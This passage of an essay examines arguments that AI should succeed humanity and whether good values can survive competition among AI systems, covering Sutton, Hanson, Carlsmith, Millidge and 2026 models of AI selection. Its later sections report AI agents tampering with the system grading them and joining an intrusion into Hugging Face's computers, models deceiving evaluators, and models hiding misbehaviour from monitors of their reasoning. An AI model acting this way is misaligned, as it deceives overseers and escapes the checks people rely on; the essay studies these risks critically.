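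According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", which is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel. In *The future of AI*, a February talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said that AI can be seen as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that people should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This is a pure form of the inevitability claim. People may need courage to face something they can't prevent, but whether they should be proud of it depends on what it is.

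In the same talk, Sutton argued that people should cooperate in a decentralised way and avoid centralised control based on fear of one another or of AI. This is a fair point about process, since governments have often used fear as an excuse for controlling people. But if power goes to the most intelligent things, as his own argument predicts, decentralisation protects human beings only for a while.

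Patel made a good objection to the idea that kinship should reassure anyone. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazi. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over events, and that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change he would get before supporting it. Sutton then warned people against feeling entitled to always have things their way because they were here first. Being first is a weak claim, but people have a stronger one because they are alive and would be harmed.

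Near the end Sutton said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is a large concession, because if most people refused, he would have to either oppose the succession or drop the requirement that it be voluntary. If the succession will happen whatever they say, their consent makes no difference to the outcome.

### Speciesism and the "worthy successor"

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" during an argument at a party, for putting human beings ahead of digital minds. Musk has told the story many times, but he is not neutral, since he later started an AI company that competes with Google. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017), and says that Page defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Accounts disagree about whether the party was in 2013 or 2015, and Page doesn't seem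 to have confirmed the remark in public. The story is decent evidence that he once argued along these lines, though weak evidence of what he thinks now.

The charge of speciesism is serious, whoever made it. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that a being's suffering matters equally whatever its species. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it was made of silicon. But equal concern for others' interests doesn't oblige anyone to make way for them. A man who thinks his neighbour's children matter as much as his own still needn't give them his house. The principle also protects human beings, since it makes it wrong to disregard people because of their species.

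In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. If some people joined the aliens because their reasoning seemed impartial, he thought we should ask those people, "Which side are you on?" On this view, caring about human beings because they are human is a kind of loyalty that requires no proof of their superiority. Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty can't justify everything. A mother may feed her own child first, but that doesn't entitle her to steal another child's dinner. A preference for human beings is therefore a good reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't justify mistreating machines that can feel.

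Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done the most to develop the merit argument, though Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1993. In his interview series The Trajectory, Faggella asks researchers what kinds of posthuman intelligence would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He has said it would need, among other traits, consciousness and an ability to keep developing new powers. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when one guest suggested AI might remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

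The merit version improves on Sutton's because it says what would count as a bad succession. Faggella can consistently oppose building a powerful machine that feels nothing, however certain it is to win. But a worthy successor would be hard to recognise, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, and a system that learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raises a version of this problem in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Some of the characters that OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o took on had already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, but that wouldn't show that they had made progress in moral philosophy.

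Even a worthy successor needn't replace anyone. If conscious, brilliant machines would be good to have, that is a reason to build some, but replacing people with them requires the further premise that, when there isn't room for everyone, resources should go to whoever can turn them into the most value. Suppose the land and electricity that keep 1,000 people alive could run a million machine minds, each as happy as a person. Anyone who only adds up happiness has to favour the machines. Robert Nozick raised this objection to utilitarianism in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from everything than other people do that they ought to give it all they have. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion, but most people take it as a sign that ethics involves more than adding up happiness. Faggella has written of a successor "above man as man is above rodents".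 People would have good reason to fear such a successor if it treated them the way they treat rodents.

### Hanson's copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University is harder to classify. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he assumed that engineers will learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy, which he called an em, on a computer. He used standard economics to work out what would follow. If running an em costs $2 an hour and a copy of an excellent tax lawyer earns $50 an hour, people can profit by making more copies, and will do so until the pay falls to a little over $2. Hanson therefore expected wages close to subsistence. He thought most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human being, and the economy would double every month or so. Ordinary people would be too slow to compete,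 and those with investments would live on them.

Hanson presented this as a prediction, not a goal, but he thought that ems would probably have lives worth living. The ems might well agree. People who hated the idea of existing in ten thousand copies would refuse or work badly, and employers would copy someone else. After enough rounds of this, nearly every em would be content with long hours and low pay. Their contentment might be real, and it would count in favour of their world. But it would mainly show which people employers had chosen to copy, whereas a decent human society has to suit people it didn't select.

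### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work turns to a different worry. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for the speed and the bends. He argues that culture stays adaptive if there are many different cultures and the bad ones die out quickly enough to keep up with environmental change and random drift. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon wiped out those that went wrong. Today there are far fewer cultures, their elites copy one another across the world, and cultures hardly ever die. The world economy also doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

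Hanson excludes technology and business from this complaint because a single firm can try a new method and its rivals can copy it. He is worried about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as when to marry and how many children to have. His best evidence is that about two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is below replacement. He expects population and then innovation to decline, while small, fertile religious groups take over. He says the Amish double every twenty years. At that rate, the current population of about 400,000 would reach 13 billion by about 2325. But this assumes that for three centuries they will keep the same birth rate and lose no more of their children to the outside world than they do now, even after they have run out of farmland.

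He also lists mental illness, drug addiction, over-regulation of commerce and too much spending on education as possible signs of drift. The evidence for these is much weaker. He doesn't show that more regulation causes countries to leave fewer descendants, and some of the items look like complaints an economist might make regardless of drift.

Hanson uses the idea of adaptiveness in more than one way, and in his 2021 essay *On Evolved Values* it is part of a forecast. Evolution has left human beings with a jumble of desires that used to result in children. With enough further selection, he argues, their descendants, biological or artificial, will simply know that they want more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, so he evidently does not think that whatever selection favours is good.

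*Our Big Oops* treats adaptiveness mainly as a condition for achieving other goals. It answers a reader who cares only about those goals, and not whether his behaviour is adaptive, by pointing out that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. This is true, and it doesn't assume that survival is good. But if a people can outgrow its rivals only by giving up its kindness to strangers, growth won't preserve that kindness.

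The condition also matters only as much as lasting does. Hanson warns that someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of having descendants will leave fewer people inclined to build bridges. That may be a real loss, but people can still use the bridge for a century, and a stranger's grandchildren can copy it. He admits that people may choose not to compete in evolution, provided they accept that the future will be less like them. The only alternative he sees is for a strong government over all of civilisation to stop evolution, which he thinks would risk slow decay.

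He sometimes comes close to treating adaptiveness as his moral standard. He speaks of a "road of progress" and of "dysfunction", and in a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says that since learning about drift he can no longer be loyal to his own culture or its key norms, which a forecast alone wouldn't bring about. But when he considers remedies, he judges them by ordinary standards. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, he says, at "obviously severe costs". He also says that AI systems would add to the pressure of selection if they were free to evolve cultures of their own. Someone who feared drift above everything would therefore have a reason to welcome them, though they would preserve the process of selection and not necessarily anything that people now value.

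### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit tries to explain why successionist ideas spread and leaves aside whether they are true. In his account, most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could destroy humanity, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve over the prospect of becoming obsolete, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. A story in which they are heroes bringing about something inevitable and wonderful relieves all this discomfort. Kulveit thinks people keep recombining existing ideas until they find such a story, and he finds the ingredients in Moravec's idea of machines as our children and Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics. He also cites an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

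This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it, and a motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. His method can also be used against his own side, since the belief that human beings are irreplaceable is comforting too. His explanation does mean that if successionism becomes more popular among AI engineers, that won't show they have seen something others have missed, because the idea would spread among them either way.

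Kulveit's direct arguments, which he puts in an appendix, vary in strength. He says that people should distrust anyone who claims to know the arc of history, because every genocidal ideology has done so. But the abolitionist minister Theodore Parker also made such a claim when he spoke of the arc of the moral universe in 1853. Kulveit is more convincing when he says that successionists often retreat to the modest claim that some kind of handover might one day be desirable, then go back to claiming that whatever handover happens by default will be good. He also argues that human beings could become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding anything so hard to undo. A handover chosen by a wiser humanity would be different from one that happened because machines outcompeted us.

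### Parents and children

Moravec, Sutton and Hanson all compare AI systems to children. This is their most appealing argument, because parents do accept that others will succeed them. Hanson relies on it most, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines people's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, engineers are now giving AIs human "genes" such as laughter, friendship, music and law, and the AIs will pass them on. Natural selection, he writes, "does not approve of your favoring your generation over future generations".

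Hanson means that an instinct to fight one's own descendants would tend to die out, not that natural selection approves of anything. But this is true only of descendants who carry the genes for that instinct. A mother's love for her baby evolved because babies carry their parents' DNA, and no such history connects her to a chatbot. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson fails to distinguish cultural from genetic inheritance.

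Still, adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry, and someone might come to feel the same about a machine he had brought up. But very few people are bringing up these machines. A model that a company in California trains mostly on English text learns few of the songs or jokes of a Quechua-speaking farmer in Peru, and she might reasonably see it as somebody else's child.

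Hanson treats fear of AI as one case of a general fear of changing values, a reframing that Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, finds "extremely compelling". Parents put up with a great deal of such change. A father may be glad that his daughter will outlive him even if she leaves the family's church, marries a man he can't stand and moves to the other side of the world. Over centuries the differences grow. A reader who commented on Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* imagined people from 1500 looking into a crystal ball and being horrified to see women voting and owning land. They would have been wrong to be horrified, and people today are probably wrong about some of what would shock them in the year 2500.

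But parents don't accept everything. If a son planned to put his parents out on the street, or enjoyed torturing animals, they might still love him, but they would lock the door or call the police, and his strangeness would not be the reason. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, makes the same distinction in reconstructing Hanson's view in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to kill, to seize power and to leave a future with almost nothing of value in it. Hanson says that neither AI conduct nor AI values are likely to be worse, so the extra fear is mere partiality. As Carlsmith notes, the argument depends on whether Hanson is right about that. Hanson's main assurance in 2023 was that engineers monitor and test AI agents too closely for them to turn murderous without warning, which is a claim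 about engineering and doesn't depend on kinship.

Hanson's own forecast makes his assurance about laughter and friendship less comforting. If enough selection leads every kind of descendant to value having more descendants above all, AIs will keep their sense of humour only as long as it helps them multiply, so it is little comfort that they have one now.

Hanson calls AIs whose values people have fully aligned with their own "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". On the podcast, Patel made a kinder and, I think, better comparison, to raising a child. Parents don't decide that a son will become president, but they do spend about eighteen years trying to make him honest, so that if he gets power he will use it decently, and nobody calls this slavery. Hanson has a point about what comes afterwards, because parents eventually let go, and no good parent would do what a company would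 be doing if it kept a conscious machine obedient for ever.

Parents usually leave their houses to their children because they expect to die, not because the children have become better at running a household. Parents also can't choose a child's character, which is why people often forgive them when a child turns out badly. Sutton says that in the new age people will design their successors and understand how they work. If he is right, the designers will have far less excuse than parents do for successors that turn out badly.

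## Whether good values can survive competition among AIs, 2004–2026

Sutton expects people to design their successors, and designers can at least try to give a machine good values. But if the machines compete with one another for electricity, money and computers, those values have to survive the competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that they might not. He was answering people who assume that evolution will keep producing consciousness, music and friendship because it has so far.

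### Workers without minds

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have moved their minds into computers and can buy standard software for particular mental tasks. One person replaces her own arithmetic, then her translation, then her planning with this software, and each change makes her faster and cheaper to run. Her rivals do the same. Bostrom feared this could lead to an economy full of intelligent activity in which nobody experiences anything. In another scenario, workers remain conscious but no longer have fun. Joking, dancing and music take time and energy, and he thought they might have lasted partly because they advertise a person's qualities to mates and allies. If people could inspect one another's abilities directly, these displays would be a waste.

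Competitive pressure is strongest where income barely covers costs, as in Hanson's forecast for copied minds. Suppose a worker would earn just enough to pay its running costs if it worked the whole time, but it spends 5% of its working time listening to music. It falls 5% short every month, and the computer's owner soon switches it off. A worker with income to spare could keep listening indefinitely.

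The first scenario also assumes that a conscious mind takes more resources to run than an unconscious one that does the same work. Nobody knows whether it does, and Verdon did not know the opposite either. Bostrom was describing a possibility, but that possibility is still a good reason not to rely on competition alone to preserve what people care about.

Bostrom's remedy was to change which activities were profitable. A government could tax mindless work, much as it can charge a dye works for dumping waste. A country that did this alone would lose business to others, so he thought that under some conditions only a global policy would be enough.

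The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection can act on AI systems even if no human minds are copied. His conditions are close to Lewontin's. Developers build many different systems and base new ones on earlier ones, and some systems get far more use than others. He called an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads systems like itself at the expense of others, whatever it intends.

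Suppose two firms sell AI assistants to online shops. One assistant never misleads customers, while the other misleads them slightly and closes 10% more sales. Shops will switch to the second, and its maker will base the next version on it, although nobody wanted a dishonest machine. Hendrycks thought the usual limits on selfishness would be weak here, because people and AI systems are not relatives, and a system much faster and more capable than people may have little to gain from dealing with them repeatedly.

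The same shops would quickly get rid of an assistant that deleted their files. Selection can therefore also favour good behaviour, provided that whoever chooses the system notices the harm and suffers from it. A shop suffers little when its assistant misleads a customer who never finds out. The indicator claim has the same weakness here as in the example of the square full of tourists.

### Rivals who would agree to slow down

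Joe Carlsmith took up the question in "Can goodness compete?", a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. By goodness he meant things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and time to reflect on what is good. Competitors win through power, which is different from goodness, so every chance to trade some goodness for power looks like a way to get ahead.

Carlsmith first set aside two more familiar worries. One is that human workers won't be able to compete with machines. He thinks they won't in almost any job, but that this doesn't settle what happens to human values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents' values direct the guard's work, and people might direct AI workers in the same way. The other is that engineers may find it harder to aim an AI at something good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith supposed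 that they had solved this problem, and asked whether someone with good values and perfectly obedient machines could still lose.

Part of the danger is negative-sum competition, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith's example is a race to colonise the universe, in which two equally matched fleets will get 50 galaxies each as long as they travel at the same speed. One fleet wants to fill its galaxies with happy beings, the other with paperclips. If they race, each burns 20 of its galaxies as fuel and has 30 left, whereas if both go slowly, each keeps all 50.

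Both fleets want an agreement, but it would be hard to maintain because either could gain by speeding up while the other kept its word. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty but is fairly hopeful, because better technology may help rivals make credible promises and because nobody in such a race wants the waste.

### Locusts

He is less hopeful about the strategy-stealing assumption. This is AI researcher Paul Christiano's name for the idea that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy, so they have no built-in disadvantage and differ from their rivals only in how they use what they win. The paperclip-maker copied a winning strategy by putting off making paperclips until Land's self-improving machine was no longer a threat.

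Carlsmith thinks it could fail against agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If locusts replace the paperclip fleet, they count the 20 galaxies they burn as a success and go on to burn the other 30. They gain nothing by going slowly, so they have no reason to bargain. They may also travel faster. Carlsmith imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A fleet that wants to use the galaxy can't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy.

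How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith says he is no expert. Nothing travels faster than light, so the extra fuel may save very little time. A ship moving at 99% of the speed of light takes about 101,000 years to cross 100,000 light-years, and a ship at 99.9% arrives only about 900 years earlier. If settlers can easily defend a galaxy, whoever gets there first can keep it, and the locusts gain only where the race was close. If attackers have the advantage, everyone has to keep building weapons, which locusts enjoy doing.

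One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage, and concluded that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by roughly a fifth. This estimate is speculative, since no such war has been fought, but even if it is right, the loss would be large.

Some of Carlsmith's other examples are more familiar. A ruler who won't lie or break treaties may lose to one who will. Someone who has to protect fragile human beings has a weakness that an opponent with no humans to protect does not. An agent that stops to ask whether its plan will cause suffering may lose to one that never asks. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values saves the resources needed to make sure they do. People sometimes reply that liberal countries have done well against dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that very few of the possible political systems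 have been tried in a hundred years of history.

He admits that his choice of rival made the problem harder. A bad agent may also have scruples or fragile dependants, and then the good agent's disadvantage disappears. Which competitor wins also depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. It would be surprising if good values did as well as every other possible set of values, but a set that beats them may never arise.

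But agents can become more like locusts gradually. A man may plan to make a fortune and then retire to paint, but find at sixty that he cares only about the fortune. Competition favours this change, because people who retire to paint stop accumulating. Carlsmith calls this a gradient. It is a particular risk for anyone who relies on stealing strategies, since that plan works only if a good agent keeps its values while imitating a locust for a thousand years.

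### What a locust world might contain

People who worry about competition among AIs often expect it to end in something like a grey slime that copies itself forever. Carlsmith thinks this may be too bleak, because competitors would have to build spaceships and solve new problems before their rivals, and so would probably need to be very intelligent. A questioner suggested that a simple blight might spread more efficiently. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, since viruses do kill people, but thought that the more intelligent competitors would probably win in a world with many of them.

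Clever locusts might be conscious. If consciousness comes with any mind that has a good enough model of itself and the world, competition can't remove it without removing abilities that locusts need. Nobody knows whether this is so. Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure and beauty would survive. Some people say that beauty is just good design, as in a gazelle, but he replies that missiles are well designed and not very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, though locusts would have no reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help them. Their world might also be varied, as different strategies kept displacing one another.

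Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature today, which some find wonderful and others horrifying. Consciousness alone wouldn't make that world good, because the locusts might be miserable. He thinks people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition happen, because it could plausibly turn out very badly.

### The cost of preventing it

If locusts can't be part of an agreement, the others have to stop anyone from creating them, or stop them from growing. That might mean limits on space travel, reproduction, weapons or technical progress. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could become a tyranny. It could also keep out newcomers who would have done better, as guilds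 and monopolies often have.

Prevention might not be possible. The government would have to foresee new threats over a very long time and watch for them among its own officials. It would also have trouble recognising a locust, because a good agent that had copied a locust's strategy would look the same until it stopped. Amazon had no full year of profit until 2003, nine years after its founding, because it kept spending on growth, and an inspector looking only at its accounts might have taken it for a locust. Even if people did restrain themselves, they might one day meet aliens who had not, though Carlsmith answers that life may be so rare that none are within reach.

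Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable constraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. One questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and he accepted that the true answer might be rather boring. His argument is a strong objection to the unlimited form of the process claim. It is weaker against someone who wants open competition for the next fifty years, because he is discussing the very long term and doesn't estimate when such a rival might appear.

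### Competition as a source of values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more favourable account of competition in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025. He was responding to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes competition forcing everyone to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win. Millidge argues that human values themselves came out of harsh competition, so competition can't always destroy values.

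He starts with plankton, which exist in many thousands of kinds. One might expect a single best kind to have replaced the rest, because they compete fiercely for light in water that is much the same everywhere. But a cell that uses more energy to grow faster has less left for defence, and when one kind becomes very common, others evolve to exploit it.

Millidge then explains several human feelings as solutions to problems of cooperation. A group that works together does better than the same people working separately, so affection and loyalty are useful. Groups fail if members cheat, so people also evolved anger, which makes them punish cheats, and envy, which he thinks helps stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Societies then turn such feelings into ideas they can teach, such as justice and duty. On this view, AI systems that have to live with one another might develop something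 similar.

For this to work, he says, the agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, a memory of how others have behaved, and a way to communicate. Cheating has to be possible, or there would be no need for values that prevent it. The agents' ability to calculate must also be limited. "Don't steal" is a useful rule for people who can't work out each time whether a theft would benefit them, but an AI that could do so might have no rule at all and steal whenever it would benefit.

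The condition of equal power is less strict than it sounds. Suppose the strongest of five agents has 30 units of power and the others have 20, 20, 15 and 15. It can beat any one of them, but not all four together, who have 70. Millidge calls this the gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody, and he expects most of the politics to happen in that gap. If most of the AI systems in a population are decent, they have a strong reason to unite against one that isn't.

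AI systems may not meet these conditions for long. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to trust generals who might overthrow him. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge expects that AI systems might share thoughts directly, read one another's minds and merge, and he accepts that this could end with a single mind that nobody can check. He hopes it would have attractive values because it would have had to persuade others to join it. That may work for those worth recruiting, but humans might have little to offer.

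Commenters who disagreed with him made two good points. The first was that caring about a friend differs from acting like a friend because it is useful. Someone who does the second will betray the friend as soon as the friendship stops being useful, and the commenter who made this point saw no reason to care whether that kind of cooperation survives. The second point was that people cooperate mostly with others of similar power. Their cooperation has not protected chickens, more than 70 billion of which they kill for food every year. Competition could likewise produce loyalty, fairness and even love among AI systems, none of it extended to humans.

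### Selecting AI systems for success

Three papers from 2026 make the discussion more exact. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing each system gets. In the model, a system's fitness is the amount of computing it gets. People can't control what successors a system proposes, and the systems don't communicate with one another or adapt to human behaviour.

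In the long run, a system's success depends on how fit its descendants are. Suppose one program has a fitness of 5 but designs successors whose fitness is only 1, while another has a fitness of 2 and so do all its successors. After ten generations the first line has grown fivefold and the second about a thousandfold. Fitness can fall in this model, even towards zero. Harris found, however, that average fitness climbs to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself that only ever copies itself.

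That result is about fitness, so it helps people only to the extent that fitter programs are more useful to them. Even a good average may not be enough, because if dangerous programs fall to one in a million, ten million running programs will still include ten dangerous ones. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection will favour both. A program that scores 10 for ability and 3 for deception gets more computing power than an honest one that scores 10 for ability, so the most deceptive of the ablest programs come to dominate.

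If people allocate computing to AIs according to their impressions, they may favor AIs that only appear good. Something similar happened in Asian rice fields, where people weeded by hand for centuries. One kind of barnyard grass came to look so much like young rice that weeders left it alone. This resemblance evolved without any intent to deceive. Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by allocating computing according to performance on well-defined tasks instead. This should help where such tasks exist. A test can check whether a program has sorted a list, but it is hard to write one that checks whether a program gave a grieving widow honest advice.

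Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the fear of ambitious machines rests on a false comparison with living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given it a drive to survive and ways of judging what helps. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Large language models produce text for people and get their goals from users' prompts, so he concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, compete or dominate. He also concludes that they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and he thinks the real task is getting them to apply those values well.

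This is a fair warning against assuming that a clever machine must want what a clever ape would want. But a thing can spread without wanting to. Chain letters have no drives, yet people made more copies of those that promised luck and threatened misfortune than of those that didn't. A language model can also pursue an assigned goal by methods nobody wanted. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention a test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. That doesn't show that the agents had a drive to dominate, but it shows that lacking one is not much protection against such behavior.

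### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, ask when selection would favour AI systems that give up resources to help people. In their model, an aligned copy of an AI uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to multiply. For selection to favour the aligned copy, it needs a reward that its rivals don't get. Making people richer is not enough, because richer people can support every AI system, including those that did nothing for them.

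They find such a reward in accidents. Copies of the same AI share software and equipment, so one fault can stop them all, and people then decide which to restart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a normal year each self-directed copy turns into 3 and each aligned copy into 2. In two years out of ten a fault stops every copy, and people restart only the aligned ones. A line with no aligned copies dies at the first fault. A fully aligned line grows 256-fold over the ten years. A line that keeps 60% of its copies aligned grows nearly 400-fold, the most of any share. Selection therefore favours keeping some, but not all, copies aligned as insurance against faults.

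The insurance is worthwhile only if people can tell who helped them. With these numbers, the best share of aligned copies is zero if people also restart more than about 43% of the self-directed copies by mistake, or if that many self-directed copies can restart themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that their own model has similar limits. In it, selection favours no alignment at all if the accuracy of human judgment falls below a minimum or AI independence rises above a maximum.

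They also explain how the advantage could wear away. AI systems can gain more by learning to repair themselves than by helping people. If the number of copies grows but the number of engineers doesn't, each copy is less likely to get help and has less reason to earn it. People may also stop judging carefully, because a company that investigates which AI systems behave well pays the whole cost while every other company shares the benefit. When fewer people check, fewer AI systems behave well, which makes checking even less worthwhile.

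Some alignment may still not be enough. If people can hold their own only when at least 70% of the copies are helpful, a line that does best when 60% are helpful will still drive people into decline. More reassuringly, AI systems that can't recover from faults without people never eliminate them in the model, because a shrinking human population weakens the AI systems too.

Moderate penalties for self-directed behaviour can make real compliance an AI's best strategy, but very strong penalties can make it better to look obedient or escape control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. If people lift the controls, alignment gradually disappears unless it is still advantageous for other reasons.

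The model simplifies a great deal, including by letting AI behaviour change only through selection. Engineers can also retrain a system directly, which is a reason for more optimism than the model allows. But the model shows that an optimist has to establish that people can recognise and reward good behaviour and will still be needed. While these conditions hold, a version of the indicator claim is true, because many of the AI systems that spread will have helped people.

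### The laboratories

AI companies also compete with one another, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed a safety rule with its competitors in mind. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

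The old pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when it was level with its rivals or behind them, and the new policy exempts those cases. The company can keep its scruple when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a careful laboratory that drops out leaves the field to careless ones. This is a case of strategy stealing, in which the careful laboratory keeps up with the others so that it can act on its own values later. The argument may be right, but a laboratory that cared only about winning would give it too, so outsiders have to judge a company by what it does when caution would set it back.

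In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. It also reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, posted "Dario is right".

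If they meant it, the laboratories were in something like the race between the two fleets, in which each side would prefer to go more slowly if the other did. The evaluators would help, because a company is more likely to keep to an agreement if it can check whether its rivals are doing the same. Public statements are easy to make, however, and none of the three had agreed to a particular speed.

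Competition had not made restraint impossible. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But a two-week pause sets a company back far less than a year-long one, and this one followed an accident that had embarrassed OpenAI.

According to the news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A large company that stays out can undo an agreement among the rest, whatever its reasons. But Zuckerberg seems to disagree with Amodei about how dangerous the race is, and evidence could change his mind about that, whereas a locust could accept the same evidence and carry on.
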